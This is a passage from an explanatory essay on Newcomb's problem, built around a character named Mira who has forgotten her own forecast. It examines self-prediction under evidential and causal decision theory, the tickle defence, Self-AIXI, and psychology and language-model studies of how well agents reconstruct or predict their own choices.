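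The decision theorist James Joyce also rejects the ban. Liu and Price examine his model in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* and argue that he and the defenders of the ban agree more than they seem to, and that they differ over how to use words such as "intention", "prediction" and "belief". The ban holds if a probability is just a disposition to bet, as in the model that Liu and Price take from Frank Ramsey, but it is easy to extend that model so that the ban fails. Mira can use her leaning towards one box to calculate the 74% if it counts as a belief about what she will do, but not if it counts only as an unfinished intention.

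### Using predictions about oneself

Even if Mira can predict her choice, the prediction would not help her make it, according to White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*. Suppose someone is deciding whether to get up and thinks she will probably stay in bed. If she took this as a reason to get up, and it persuaded her, she would no longer be likely to stay in bed, so she would no longer have that reason. The prediction is no better as a reason to stay, because she thinks it is up to her whether it comes true.

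Predicting a later choice is different from predicting the choice one is making now. White considers someone who would like to ring her mother on Mother's Day but expects to say something cruel once they are talking. The daughter could be kind, and she will be responsible if she is cruel, but White thinks her prediction is arguably a good reason not to ring. An EDT agent reasons in a similar way when she leaves Monday's envelope shut because she expects she would take both boxes after reading it.

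White adds the restriction that people should not exploit their own expected failings. *Prediction and Decision* discusses his example of Pierre, who expects to let slip a friend's secret sooner or later, so he tells it now, when it will make him popular. Pierre would have a better excuse if he told it now because he expected to do more damage by telling it later.

*Prediction and Decision* also challenges Levi's inference that an agent who is certain what she will do has no option. Since a prediction rests on evidence and a decision on reasons for acting, someone can be sure what she will do and still have to decide whether to do it. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to adopt a child, and a close friend assures her that she will. She trusts the friend completely, so she is sure she will adopt, but the decision is momentous and she has not made it yet. She can keep weighing her reasons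 without losing confidence in the prediction, because she expects the adoption to result from her decision.

A decision is pointless when the outcome does not depend on it, which can be true even if the outcome is uncertain. A person with a 30% chance of developing an illness that nothing can prevent has no decision to make about whether to develop it.

This suggests a way for Mira to reconstruct her forecast before she decides. If a friend who knows her well says that she will take one box, and she believes him, she can infer that she probably wrote "one box". Predicting her choice by herself is harder. If she goes over the considerations that are likely to persuade her, they may persuade her as she does so, and she will have made the decision she was trying to predict.

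The disputed 74% makes no difference to what Mira should do. Under EDT, she compares a 90% chance of a full box if she takes one box with a 10% chance if she takes both. The 74% is just the average of those two chances, weighted by how strongly she leans towards each choice. Under CDT, taking both boxes is better whatever the percentage. Her leaning would change what she should do under EDT only if it were such good evidence of her forecast that her act provided almost no further evidence, which is the idea behind the "tickle defence" of EDT.

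### An agent that defies its own predictions

So far the obstacles to self-prediction have come from what deliberation is like. There is also a logical obstacle, which arises when an agent hears a prediction of its choice and can respond to it. With two acts available, an agent can respond in four ways:

| The agent's rule | Hears "one box" | Hears "two boxes" | Correct announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
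| Always take one box | Takes one | Takes one | "One box" |
| Always take both | Takes both | Takes both | "Two boxes" |
| Do what was announced | Takes one | Takes both | Either |
| Do the opposite | Takes both | Takes one | None |

Suppose an agent that follows the last rule contains a component that predicts the agent's choice and announces it before the agent acts. The agent takes both boxes if the component announces "one box" and takes one if it announces "two boxes", so the announcement is always wrong. More computing power would not help, because the agent reverses whatever answer the component gives. Logicians call this reasoning a *diagonal argument*. Alan Turing used one to show that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

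The diagonal argument still allows others to predict the agent. An onlooker who knows that the component will announce "one box" can be certain that the agent will take both, as long as he keeps this to himself. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) claims more broadly that we cannot always predict an agent who is free to choose, even if we have full information about her and she leaves nothing to chance. The diagonal argument supports this claim only when the agent learns the prediction.

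For the same reason, erasing a forecast can allow it to be accurate. If Mira is contrary and has to read her forecast, it cannot be right. If the assistant burns the envelope and she forgets what was in it, she has nothing to defy, and Monday's forecast may well be correct. If she is not contrary, she can hear a correct prediction and still do what it predicts, so the diagonal argument does not support Levi's view in the ordinary case.

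### When more computing power makes the agent worse off

An agent may also be able to work out a prediction that nobody has announced. In the puzzle "agent simulates predictor", the predictor knows only which decision theory the agent uses and how much computing power the agent has. The agent uses updateless decision theory and has enough computing power to simulate the predictor completely.

The agent runs the simulation and learns what the predictor expects. Whatever the prediction is, the agent is now certain of it, and it stays the same whether the agent considers taking one box or both. Taking both therefore seems to be worth an extra $1,000, so the agent takes both. But the predictor knew enough about the agent to foresee this and left the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that could not run the simulation might have treated the prediction as depending on its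 own decision, taken one box and received $1,000,000.

This result is a difficulty for policy-based theories, which recommend taking one box even when Mira can read a forecast of "one box". Choosing a policy before observing anything keeps observations from affecting the choice, but the agent can still deduce the prediction. Once it has done so, the prediction looks the same under every policy.

In a formal model of the puzzle, the agent's trust in the predictor matters as well as the agent's computing power. The agent and the predictor both search for mathematical proofs about what the agent will do. In one version, the predictor uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and the agent uses the stronger axioms of set theory. The agent can therefore prove that Peano arithmetic is reliable, and from this that the predictor will expect one box exactly when the agent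 takes one box. The agent takes one box and gets the million.

When the agent and the predictor swap axioms, the agent can still work out what the predictor will output, but it cannot prove that the predictor's reasoning is reliable. It takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. One could defend this choice because the agent had no proof that the prediction would match its act, but it still ends up with $999,000 less than an agent correctly predicted to take only the opaque box.

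Mira would be in a similar position if she could replay Monday's thinking perfectly on Wednesday. Burning the envelope would then achieve nothing. If she had foreseen on Monday that she would replay her thinking and take both boxes once she knew the answer, she would have written "two boxes".

### An agent that is uncertain of its own policy

Self-AIXI, a mathematical model from 2023, describes an agent that predicts itself while it is still choosing. It is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent. AIXI has unlimited computing power, considers a vast range of possible environments and plans its future actions in full. Self-AIXI instead estimates what it will do later, much as it might estimate what another agent will do. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as uncertain of its own policy as well as of its environment.

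Self-AIXI considers many policies that it might be following and gives each one a weight. Its forecast of its own behaviour, written ζ, is the weighted average:

ζ = Σ ω(π) × π

Here π stands for a policy and ω(π) for its weight. As the agent acts, it gives more weight to the policies that predicted its actions well. For example, suppose it considers only two policies, one that takes one box 90% of the time and one that does so 20% of the time. If it gives them equal weight, it predicts a 55% chance that it will take one box. After it takes one box once, the weights shift to about 82% and 18%, and it predicts about a 77% chance that it will do so again.

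To choose an action, Self-AIXI calculates how much reward it can expect if it takes that action now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. The definition in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses ζ for the probabilities of every later action but not of the present one. Self-AIXI therefore evaluates its current options without considering how likely it is to choose each of them, as Levi recommends.

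However, Self-AIXI's present action affects what it expects of itself later. When it considers an action, it updates ζ as if it had already taken that action, and so treats the action as evidence of what kind of agent it is. Wyeth and colleagues note that an equation in the original proposal leaves out this update. They think this was probably a mistake, because the equation does not fit the rest of the proposal. Leaving out the update would also make Self-AIXI follow a kind of causal decision theory instead of an evidential one.

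Self-AIXI can learn to predict itself reliably only if its actual policy is among those it considers. This is hard to guarantee because the agent works out its actual policy by consulting its predictions about all the policies it considers, so the result may be too complicated to be one of them. The diagonal argument raises the most extreme version of this difficulty, since an agent might consult a prediction of its own action and do the opposite.

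Wyeth and colleagues avoid this problem with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle itself. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it is more than 50% likely to take one box, then takes both if the answer is yes and one if the answer is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, but the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly 50%. If it answers yes half the time, the program takes one box half the time, so the probability is exactly 50% and the random answer is allowed. Wyeth and colleagues prove that with such an oracle there is a class of policies that includes Self-AIXI's own. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reaches the same result with reflective oracles and with a new framework, the reflective universal inductor.

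No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle. At best, a program can produce a series of approximations that eventually settle on the right answers, without ever indicating how close the current one is.

Self-AIXI has a more serious limitation in Newcomb's problem. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, it has a model of itself but does not regard itself as part of its environment. In Newcomb's problem, that environment contains a box that someone filled or left empty after predicting the agent's choice. Self-AIXI could become more confident that it is a one-boxer without becoming more confident that the box is full, unless experience had already taught it that taking one box tends to pay.

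Self-AIXI also learns about its policy from a complete history of its own actions, the kind of record that Mira has lost. Without that history, it would have to rely on its initial weights and whatever it could infer about its past actions from its other observations.

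## Can self-understanding replace the missing record?

When Mira has lost Monday's forecast, she can still use what she knows about herself to work out what she wrote. She can do this in two ways, which can lead EDT to different choices.

She can reason from her character. Before she thinks about the boxes, she knows what sort of person she is, perhaps someone who rarely grabs small extras. She knew the same thing on Monday, so she probably wrote "one box" and the opaque box is probably full.

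She can also reason from her decision. Her forecasts are usually right, so she probably wrote "one box" if she now takes one box, and "two boxes" if she takes both.

The argument from character gives the agent one conclusion about the box, and if she is sure enough of her character, that conclusion holds whichever act she chooses. It can therefore substitute for the envelope, though Levi would object that a view about her character implies a probability for her choice. The argument from her decision gives her only two conditional statements, one for each act, so she can't use it to conclude anything about the box until she has decided. Even then, if she infers "one box" from her decision to take one box, she would lose that evidence by taking both, whereas someone who reads "one box" in an envelope can take both and still be sure that the million is there.

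### How sure of her character must she be?

Under EDT, the two acts have these values:

- One-boxing: P(forecast one box | one-box) × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: P(forecast one box | two-box) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Subtracting one from the other gives a simple test. EDT recommends one-boxing only if

P(forecast one box | one-box) − P(forecast one box | two-box) > 0.001

The 0.001 is the small prize divided by the large one. If Mira reasons only from her decision, the gap between the two probabilities is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is 800 times the minimum for EDT. If she has read the forecast, the gap is zero. If she knows her own character, the gap is somewhere in between.

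As an illustration, suppose that everyone is by character either a one-boxer or a two-boxer, and that people of both kinds act in character 90% of the time. On Monday Mira could see her character clearly, and her forecast simply reported it. On Wednesday she is less sure, and gives probability c to being a one-boxer by character. Then:

P(forecast one box | one-box) = 0.9c / (0.9c + 0.1(1 − c))

P(forecast one box | two-box) = 0.1c / (0.1c + 0.9(1 − c))

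| Credence in being a one-boxer | Box full, if she takes one | Box full, if she takes both | Gap | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | One box |
| 0.95 | 0.994 | 0.679 | 0.316 | One box |
| 0.999 | 0.99989 | 0.99107 | 0.0088 | One box |
| 0.9999 | 0.99999 | 0.99910 | 0.0009 | Both boxes |

If Mira is 95% sure that she is a one-boxer by character, she is already confident that the box is full, but EDT still strongly favours one-boxing. Taking both boxes is nine times as likely from a two-boxer as from a one-boxer, so doing it would make her doubt her view of herself and lower her probability of a full box to 0.679. An extra $1,000 does not make up for that. If she is instead 95% sure that she is a two-boxer, the box is probably empty, but EDT still recommends taking one, because the probability of a full box is again 0.316 higher if she one-boxes than if she takes both.

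EDT recommends taking both boxes only when her doubt about her character falls below about one in 8,900. A dim memory of what she wrote had to be equally reliable to change the recommendation. The thresholds match because this illustration treats a belief about her character as the same thing as a belief about what she wrote.

The more reliably people act in character, the better Mira has to know herself, because an act out of character would be stronger evidence that she had misjudged herself. If people acted in character 99% of the time, her doubt about herself would have to fall below about one in 99,000. If they did so only 60% of the time, a doubt of one in 830 would be low enough.

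In the illustration, Mira can become this sure surprisingly easily. Each similar choice she remembers making multiplies the odds by nine, so if she starts from even odds, five one-boxing choices in a row make it 59,049 to 1 that she is a one-boxer. Four leave her just short of the certainty she needs. But she also has to trust the assumption that people come in two kinds with a known rate of lapses. Few people could honestly claim to know their own character well enough to rule out a one-in-a-thousand chance that they are two-boxers whom this scheme misdescribes, and if Mira allows even that chance, EDT recommends one box again.

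### The tickle defence

In the early 1980s the philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that someone who follows EDT carefully will know herself well enough to take both boxes. Their argument, known as the tickle defence, is easiest to see in an imaginary case about smoking. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that one gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Smoking is then evidence of the gene, so EDT seems to advise against it, although abstaining would protect nobody. Defenders of EDT reply that the gene makes people smoke by making them want to. Once a person notices the craving (the "tickle"), she already has evidence of the gene, and smoking adds no more, so EDT permits her to smoke.

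Nobody feels a craving to take one box, so Eells proposed a substitute, the *metatickle*, a full description of the agent's own beliefs and desires. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) explains how it is supposed to work. Let C be the common cause of the prediction and the choice, A the act, S the state of the box and T the metatickle.

1. The common cause can influence the act only through the agent's beliefs and desires. Once these are given, it makes no further difference: Pr(A | T & C) = Pr(A | T & not-C).
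2. The agent knows her beliefs and desires, so Pr(T) = 1 and Pr(A | C) = Pr(A | not-C).
3. Probabilistic independence is symmetrical, so Pr(C | A) = Pr(C | not-A).
4. The act was evidence about the box only because it was evidence about the common cause. So it is no longer evidence about the box: Pr(S | A & T) = Pr(S | T).

The gap is now zero, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. For Mira, the common cause is whatever in her make-up led to both Monday's forecast and Wednesday's choice.

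Jeffrey's version needs no common cause. He held that people act on the beliefs and desires they have at the end of deliberation, so an agent should pick the act she expects to favour once she has made her decision. Suppose Mira has decided on one box but has not yet picked it up. Her decision makes it 90% likely that she wrote "one box". With that probability fixed, one box is worth $900,000 and both are worth $901,000, so she would rather switch. If she has decided on both, one box is worth $100,000 and both are worth $101,000, so taking both is the only decision she would still favour after making it.

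Jeffrey in effect lets Mira use an inference from her decision as a record of her forecast. She decides, infers the forecast from that decision, and keeps the inference while she reconsiders the act. This is justified only if her forecasts track her decisions and not what she finally does. If Monday's forecast also anticipated last-minute changes of mind, then switching to both boxes would be evidence that she wrote "two boxes".

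Neal describes a case where the decision does settle whether the opaque box is full. Every participant chooses at random. Half have settled on an 80% chance of taking one box and the other half on 20%. The predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly but cannot foresee the random draws, so it is right 80% of the time about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. A participant who knows that she has settled on 80% can work out that the opaque box is full, whatever the result of her own draw.

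It is often unclear what a predictor tracks. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions. No such program existed, but 65% of them took one box. Ahmed suggests that they believed the program had detected their initial inclinations, though Neal sees little reason to think they did. If Ahmed is right, anyone who could feel her inclination could guess the prediction, and under EDT she should take both boxes.

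### Do people know why they choose?

David Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Their choices may depend on something besides their beliefs and desires, or they may be unable to tell how strong those beliefs and desires are until they act.

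Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that every decision theory is hard for people to follow. CDT, for instance, requires an agent to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships. He thinks we should compare the best versions of theories, whether or not real people can carry them out. He also borrows the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's point that if people can have unconscious beliefs, they can have unconscious beliefs about those beliefs. This is a fair defence of EDT as a theory, but it helps Mira less, because she has to choose on Wednesday with the self-knowledge she has.

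Neal argues that everyone who faces Newcomb's problem knows the same rules and wants the same money, so if some people take one box and others take both, the difference must come from how they reason. Mira could therefore know all her beliefs and desires and still not know what Monday's forecast depended on. Eells had assumed that no common cause would affect which decision rule a rational person uses. Neal replies that this assumption holds only if everyone involved has solved the problem correctly, and that people have been making mistakes about it for decades.

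He illustrates this with a modified smoking case. A brain lesion causes cancer, and everybody enjoys smoking and knows that it is harmless. The lesion leads people to smoke only by making them more likely to reason like causal decision theorists. People with the lesion feel no special craving that could reveal it, so the first sign of it is their decision to smoke.

Mira could add her decision rule to what she knows about herself. But she can't predict her choice from the fact that she follows EDT until she has worked out what EDT recommends. That recommendation depends on how much she can infer about her forecast from the fact that she follows EDT. To get out of this circle, she needs an account of how her opinions should change as she thinks.

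### Does the link disappear as she deliberates?

The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed such an account in 1982. His model tracks how likely Mira thinks she is to take both boxes, together with the two probabilities in EDT's test. At each moment she becomes more inclined towards the act with the higher expected value. If the two probabilities stayed at 0.9 and 0.1, she would end up certain of taking one box.

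Skyrms then added the tickle defence by assuming that the gap shrinks to zero as she becomes sure what she will do, whichever act it is. For example, suppose the gap is 3.2 × x × (1 − x), where x is her probability of taking both boxes, so that it is 0.8 when she is evenly undecided. One-boxing looks better at first, so she leans towards it, and the gap narrows. She stops when the gap reaches 0.001, because the two acts are then equally good. At that point she is 99.97% sure that she will take one box. She becomes certain of taking both only if she starts out more than 99.97% sure that she will. Skyrms wrote that such an agent never gets rid of "those nagging Eellsian doubts", and concluded that the tickle defence does not reliably lead EDT to two-boxing.

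Huttegger objects that Mira has no good reason to stop there. Her act still carries some evidence about the box, so she could learn more about her own attitudes by thinking further. He therefore lets the gap close as she deliberates, however sure she is of her choice, and assumes that once closed it stays closed.

Suppose the gap starts at 0.8 and halves every minute. For the first nine minutes, one-boxing has the higher expected value and Mira leans towards it. In the tenth minute the gap falls below 0.001, her leaning reverses, and she moves towards taking both boxes until she is certain she will. A different speed would give the same result as long as she had time to finish. If she had to choose after five minutes, she would take one box.

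Huttegger's basic assumptions leave open what Mira then believes about the box. In his simplest version, she ends with even odds that it is full, which he regards as an artefact of requiring the two probabilities to add up to one. In a fuller version, an agent who is sure of taking both boxes can become sure that the opaque one is empty, which would be the sensible belief for Mira. If she reasons this way, she could have foreseen it on Monday and written "two boxes".

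He says the gap closes for someone who acts with what he calls *integrity*, meaning that her choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she regards as correct. It can stay open if she believes the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions. She then has to see herself partly as an onlooker would, and she may end up taking one box.

A forgotten forecast seems to meet this condition better than a stranger's prediction, because Mira herself was the predictor. If the drug erased only the forecast, she understands herself on Wednesday about as well as she did on Monday. But if on Monday she also remembered how she had chosen in several similar games, and the drug erased those memories too, then her earlier self knew her better than she now does, and even careful thought may not close that gap. The gap can also remain if her hunch on Monday and her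 choice on Wednesday both come from a habit she has never noticed.

Khan shows that Huttegger's result does not carry over to problems in which neither act dominates. In one well-known example, Death tells Tereza that he is coming for her tomorrow, and he will be waiting in whichever city he has predicted she will be in. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Surviving is worth 10 to her, dying is worth 0, and fleeing reduces either payoff by 1. Staying is worth 10 × P(Death in Aleppo | she stays), and fleeing is worth 9 − 10 × P(Death in Aleppo | she flees). The two options are worth the same when these probabilities add up to 0.9.

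If Death is right 99% of the time, the probabilities start at 0.01 and 0.99. They converge as Tereza deliberates, but Huttegger's conditions do not determine where they meet. If they meet halfway, at 0.5, she should stay. If the higher one falls to 0.01, she should flee. Khan thinks the halfway point is the most plausible because both starting figures reflect the same fact about Death's reliability. Some causal decision theorists say Tereza should flee with probability 0.474, but she would reach that figure only if her deliberation happened to follow exactly the right path.

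In Newcomb's problem, the meeting point makes no difference to the choice, because two-boxing dominates. But Tereza's case shows one way self-understanding falls short of a record. An agent may learn that her act is no longer evidence about the forecast without learning what the forecast was. If she opened an envelope containing the forecast, she would learn both.

### Should a known one-boxer take both boxes?

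Pruss (2025), in *An instability in Newcomb one-boxing*, argues that people who know they are one-boxers have a reason to take both boxes. If the predictor is highly accurate but fallible, an agent who knows she has the character of a one-boxer also knows that the predictor expected her to one-box. She therefore knows that the million is there and should take both boxes. She also predicts that she won't, which Pruss does not find odd because people often foresee that they will fail to do the rational thing. An agent who knows she has the character of a two-boxer knows that the opaque box is empty and should also take both. So someone who discovers that she is firmly committed to one-boxing has a reason to break that commitment, while a committed two-boxer has no such reason.

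This argument from character does not work for someone who reasons only from her decision. If Mira's only evidence that she wrote "one box" is that she is about to take one box, she cannot use that evidence as a reason to take both.

Even as an argument from character, it requires more than ordinary self-knowledge if Mira follows EDT, which still recommends one box when she is 95% or 99.9% confident in her character, as the table shows. The predictor's fallibility does not weaken the argument. Suppose Mira is certain of her character, but Monday's forecast had a 10% chance of misreporting it, for reasons unrelated to what she does on Wednesday. The box is then full with probability 0.9 whichever act she chooses, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

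Pruss's conclusion is more likely to fail if the forecast reflected something besides Mira's character. Suppose it is certain that she is a one-boxer, but she acts out of character one time in ten. Suppose also that she foresees 1% of these lapses and never predicts one that doesn't happen. The box is then certain to be full if she takes one box, and has a 0.99 probability of being full if she takes both. This difference of 0.01 is ten times what EDT needs to recommend one-boxing. EDT agrees with Pruss only if she foresees fewer than one lapse in a thousand. A stranger who knew only her general character might foresee that few, but a person forecasting her own choice two days ahead would probably foresee more.

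Policy-based theories reject an earlier step in the argument. Pruss thinks it should be uncontroversial that anyone who knows what the predictor did ought to take both boxes, though he mentions that some people disagree. Followers of functional decision theory disagree, so they can be completely certain that they are one-boxers.

If Mira would take both boxes whether she learned that she was a one-boxer or a two-boxer, one could argue that she should take both without finding out. The philosopher John Pollock argued this way in 2010 about a predictor who relies on a gene. He said that someone who knew which variant she had would take both boxes, so someone who doesn't know should also take both, and should not pay $500 for a genetic test. Ahmed replies that the test changes the problem. Before the test, her act is a sign of what is in the box, and afterwards it is not, so different acts can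 be rational at the two times.

Neal sides with Pollock, but an evidentialist should give Ahmed's reply. Pollock's argument is the dominance argument with characters or genes in place of full and empty boxes, and an evidentialist rejects it for the same reason she rejects the original. Even if perfect self-knowledge would lead Mira to take both boxes, that is no reason to take both when she lacks that knowledge.

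### Does self-understanding stop it being a Newcomb problem?

Neal's condition is that nothing the agent knows may change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy, given her act. He considers her private knowledge, including how her deliberations are going, the biggest threat to this condition.

Mira's knowledge of her own character breaks the condition in the illustration above. With a credence of 0.95 in being a one-boxer, she thinks her forecast is 99.4% likely to be right if she takes one box, but only 32.1% if she takes both. Neal tolerates small departures, but by his standard this is no longer a Newcomb problem. EDT and CDT still give different answers to it. The gap in EDT's test is the sum of the two accuracies minus one, so it can be well above 0.001 even when one accuracy is very low.

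Neal calculates how much different kinds of self-knowledge matter when a predictor sorts people into groups and is right 70% of the time overall. If a participant knows both her group and how often the predictor expects one-boxing from it, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box. If she doesn't know her group, her estimate of the predictor's accuracy stays at 70%. It also stays at 70% if she knows her group but has no idea how its members tend to choose, provided nothing else distinguishes the groups. Her own choice is then evidence of what people like her do, and so of what the predictor expected of her.

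Neal also considers private facts that the predictor doesn't use, such as whether the participant has developed a headache while deliberating. If only a fifth of participants have a headache, one who does may lower her estimate of the predictor's accuracy in her own case to about 56%, because the predictor could be right 70% of the time overall while doing badly with people like her. In Neal's most extreme example, the participant belongs to a small group and expects two-boxing to be common, though less so in her own group. Her estimate is 76.9% if she takes one box and 28.7% if she takes both. The million is then still 5.6 percentage points more likely to be there if she takes one box, so EDT favors one-boxing by about $55,000.

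When Mira made the forecast herself, the main reason her choice might be poor evidence of what she predicted is that she has learnt something since. A stranger may have missed something peculiar about her, but she already knew on Monday most of what she knows about herself on Wednesday. If on Tuesday she comes across a new argument for taking both boxes, one she could not have allowed for in her forecast, then taking both because of it is little evidence that she wrote "two boxes".

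Mira also knows how the predictor thinks, which Neal's participants usually don't. Neal recommends that a predictor who wants a genuine Newcomb problem keep its categories secret, but this is harder when Mira is her own predictor. If she remembers that on Monday she just asked herself whether she was a greedy person, she can ask again on Wednesday, and unless her answer has changed, she will know what she wrote. To leave her with a real Newcomb problem, the drug would have to erase her memory of how she made the forecast as well as what it was.

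## How accurately do people and machines reconstruct their own past choices?

The examples so far have assumed that Mira's forecasts are right nine times in ten, and have given her whatever confidence in her own character the calculation needed. Psychologists have measured how well people recover choices they made a few minutes earlier, and computer scientists have run related tests on language models, the programs behind chatbots. None of these studies used a Newcomb problem, and no participant's reward depended on a prediction of what they would choose. The studies measure how often reconstructions are right and in which direction they tend to err, but they can't settle whether anyone should take one box.

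### Repeating guesses from two minutes ago

Sawa, Cremer and colleagues (2026), in *I would not have done that*, ran three experiments with 500 people in all. In the first, 300 people searched a six-by-six grid for hidden black squares and lost a point for every white square they touched. After four rounds, the experimenters told them where all the black squares in round one had been and offered them $2 to repeat their original guesses in order, including mistakes, or $1 for coming close.

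People touched 13.78 white squares on average in round one, but when they replayed it about two minutes later, they reproduced only 8.61 of these misses. A separate group of 49 had to name a figure before replaying the round and also guessed low, averaging 7.29 when the true average was 12.49, so the shortfall was not just a result of hurrying to finish. Most people had some idea that they were falling short, since 60% said they had touched fewer white squares the second time. But those who thought they had matched their original number were still about five short.

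Half the participants had played later rounds in which every board was symmetrical, and had learnt to use the symmetry. They recalled about as many misses from their first round as the other participants did. The experimenters had expected them to recall fewer, because they would remember that round as if they had already known the rule.

The grid also has a weakness as a test of memory. Good play means touching fewer squares, so someone who forgets a random subset of their guesses will seem to remember playing better than they did. The other two experiments therefore had everyone recall the same number of choices. On each trial, participants picked one of three boxes. One held gems, worth a point each, and the other two held worthless stones. Each box was labelled with a word and the number of gems or stones inside, from one to five. One of the three positions never held gems, but participants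 weren't told this at the start. Afterwards, they saw the same boxes again and tried to repeat their choices. Each experiment had 100 participants, with 60 trials in the second experiment and 50 in the third.

| | Chance | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated their choice | 33% | 66% | 65% |
| Repeated it, when it had found gems | 33% | 70% | 69% |
| Repeated it, when it had found stones | 33% | 63% | 62% |
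| Forgot a choice of gems, then picked the position that never held any | 50% | 40% | 38% |
| Forgot a choice, then picked the higher number of the other two boxes | 50% | 65% | 66% |

The 66% score overstates how much people remembered. As Sawa and colleagues point out, someone can repeat an old choice because she remembers it, because she knows what she would have done, or because she looks at the same boxes and makes the same choice afresh. If people either remembered or guessed blindly, that score would mean they remembered 49% of their choices. If their guesses were right half the time, they would have remembered only 32%.

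### Mistakes that make sense

The last two rows of the table show how people guessed. They include only trials on which participants misidentified their earlier choice, so accurate memory cannot explain the answers.

When participants who had originally picked the box with gems failed to repeat that choice, they picked one of the two boxes of stones instead. One of these was in the position that never held gems. Blind guessers would pick it half the time, but participants picked it less often, as if they had reasoned that they would never have chosen that position. Attraction to the winning box can't explain this, because neither of the two boxes held gems.

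The numbers on the boxes had a similar effect. High numbers were sensible choices in the original game, because gems earned points and stones didn't lose any. When people forgot which box they had picked, they tended to choose the higher-numbered of the other two.

Some of these errors might also arise because people confuse considering a choice with making it, as when someone nearly picked a box marked "5" and later remembers picking it. But this would not easily explain the timing of the errors in the second experiment. In the original game, people learnt only gradually to avoid the bad position. When they tried to repeat their choices, they avoided it from the first few trials, although they could not have known to avoid it that early in the original game.

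### Deciding again

Sawa and colleagues suggest that people reconstruct a past decision by making it again, using their current way of choosing as a model of their earlier one. This saves them from storing a separate model of each past self. It should usually work, because most of the decisions people need to recall are recent and their way of choosing changes slowly. It fails when they have learnt something in the meantime, because they then remember choosing as if they had already known it.

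The third experiment offers some indirect support. Before participants repeated their choices, the experimenters told them about the bad position and marked in green the box that had held the gems. If participants had been knowingly claiming better choices than they had made, this should have strengthened the bias. It didn't, and participants now reproduced more of their early picks of the bad position. Sawa and colleagues think this may be because people who can see the answer can't decide again as if they didn't know it. A direct test would have to vary whether participants can see the answer within a single experiment.

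Mira uses the same shortcut when she infers her earlier forecast from her current decision. Suppose she wrote "one box" on Monday, but a friend persuaded her on Tuesday to take both boxes. When she decides again now, she chooses both, so she infers that she forecast "two boxes" and expects the opaque box to be empty, although it contains the million.

Even when the shortcut gives the right answer, she might mistake the inference for a memory. Participants in the third experiment could partly tell the difference, since their confidence ratings averaged 61 when they were right and 47 when they were wrong. But they were more confident when they correctly recalled a success than a failure (64 against 59), which suggests that confidence depends on more than accuracy.

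Participants were wrong about one time in three. Mira would surely do better, because she has one striking forecast to recall and they had dozens of nearly identical choices. But her error rate would have to be thousands of times lower than theirs to reach one in 8,900, the point at which EDT's recommendation changes.

### Misremembered predictions

Psychologists have studied how people remember their own predictions since the 1970s. They call the main finding *hindsight bias*, the feeling of having known all along how something would turn out. In *Hindsight Bias* (2012), Roese and Vohs write that it can involve misremembering what one predicted, believing that the event was always likely, or overrating one's ability to predict.

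Before President Nixon's visit to China, people in an early study estimated how likely he was to meet Mao. After the visit, those who had thought a meeting unlikely recalled having thought it likely. Sawa and colleagues cite later studies that found similar effects in people's memories of their predictions about elections and the Super Bowl. They also describe a study of people who had taken an IQ test several months earlier. These people remembered their answers as more accurate than they had been, and recalled giving correct answers to questions they had never seen.

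Flattering errors about one's own past need not all come from vanity. Someone who usually treats people fairly but cannot remember how he behaved on one occasion has good reason to infer that he was fair then too. This inference will be wrong exactly when he acted out of character.

The predictions about Nixon, elections and football concerned public events, but if hindsight bias also affects forecasts of one's own choices, it could mislead Mira about her accuracy. For example, suppose her forecasts are right half the time, but she misremembers four out of five of her failures as successes. She will believe that she is right 90% of the time, so EDT will seem to recommend taking one box, although at her true accuracy of 50% it recommends taking both. She therefore needs to estimate her accuracy from written records of past forecasts, not from memory.

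### Language models that predict themselves

Researchers can ask a language model how it would respond to a prompt, then give it that prompt to see whether it was right. The model is predicting its response rather than remembering an earlier one, but Mira does something similar when she asks herself what she would have written on Monday.

In *Looking Inward* (2024; ICLR 2025), Binder, Chua and colleagues asked language models questions such as what the second character of their reply to a given prompt would be. Without special training, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on examples of its own behaviour, and trained another model on the same number of examples of that behaviour. On new sets of prompts, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly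 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on its own behaviour, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o's. The researchers concluded that each model had some access to facts about itself that the other lacked, perhaps because it could simulate its own reply internally.

They then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's replies. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. That suits a model predicting what it will do now, but the same method would tend to give the wrong answer if someone asked what it had done before the change, just as people tend to get a past choice wrong when they reconstruct it by deciding again. The models also could not predict features of long replies, such as the sentiment of a film review, and had no advantage in predicting whether hints or follow-up questions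 would sway them.

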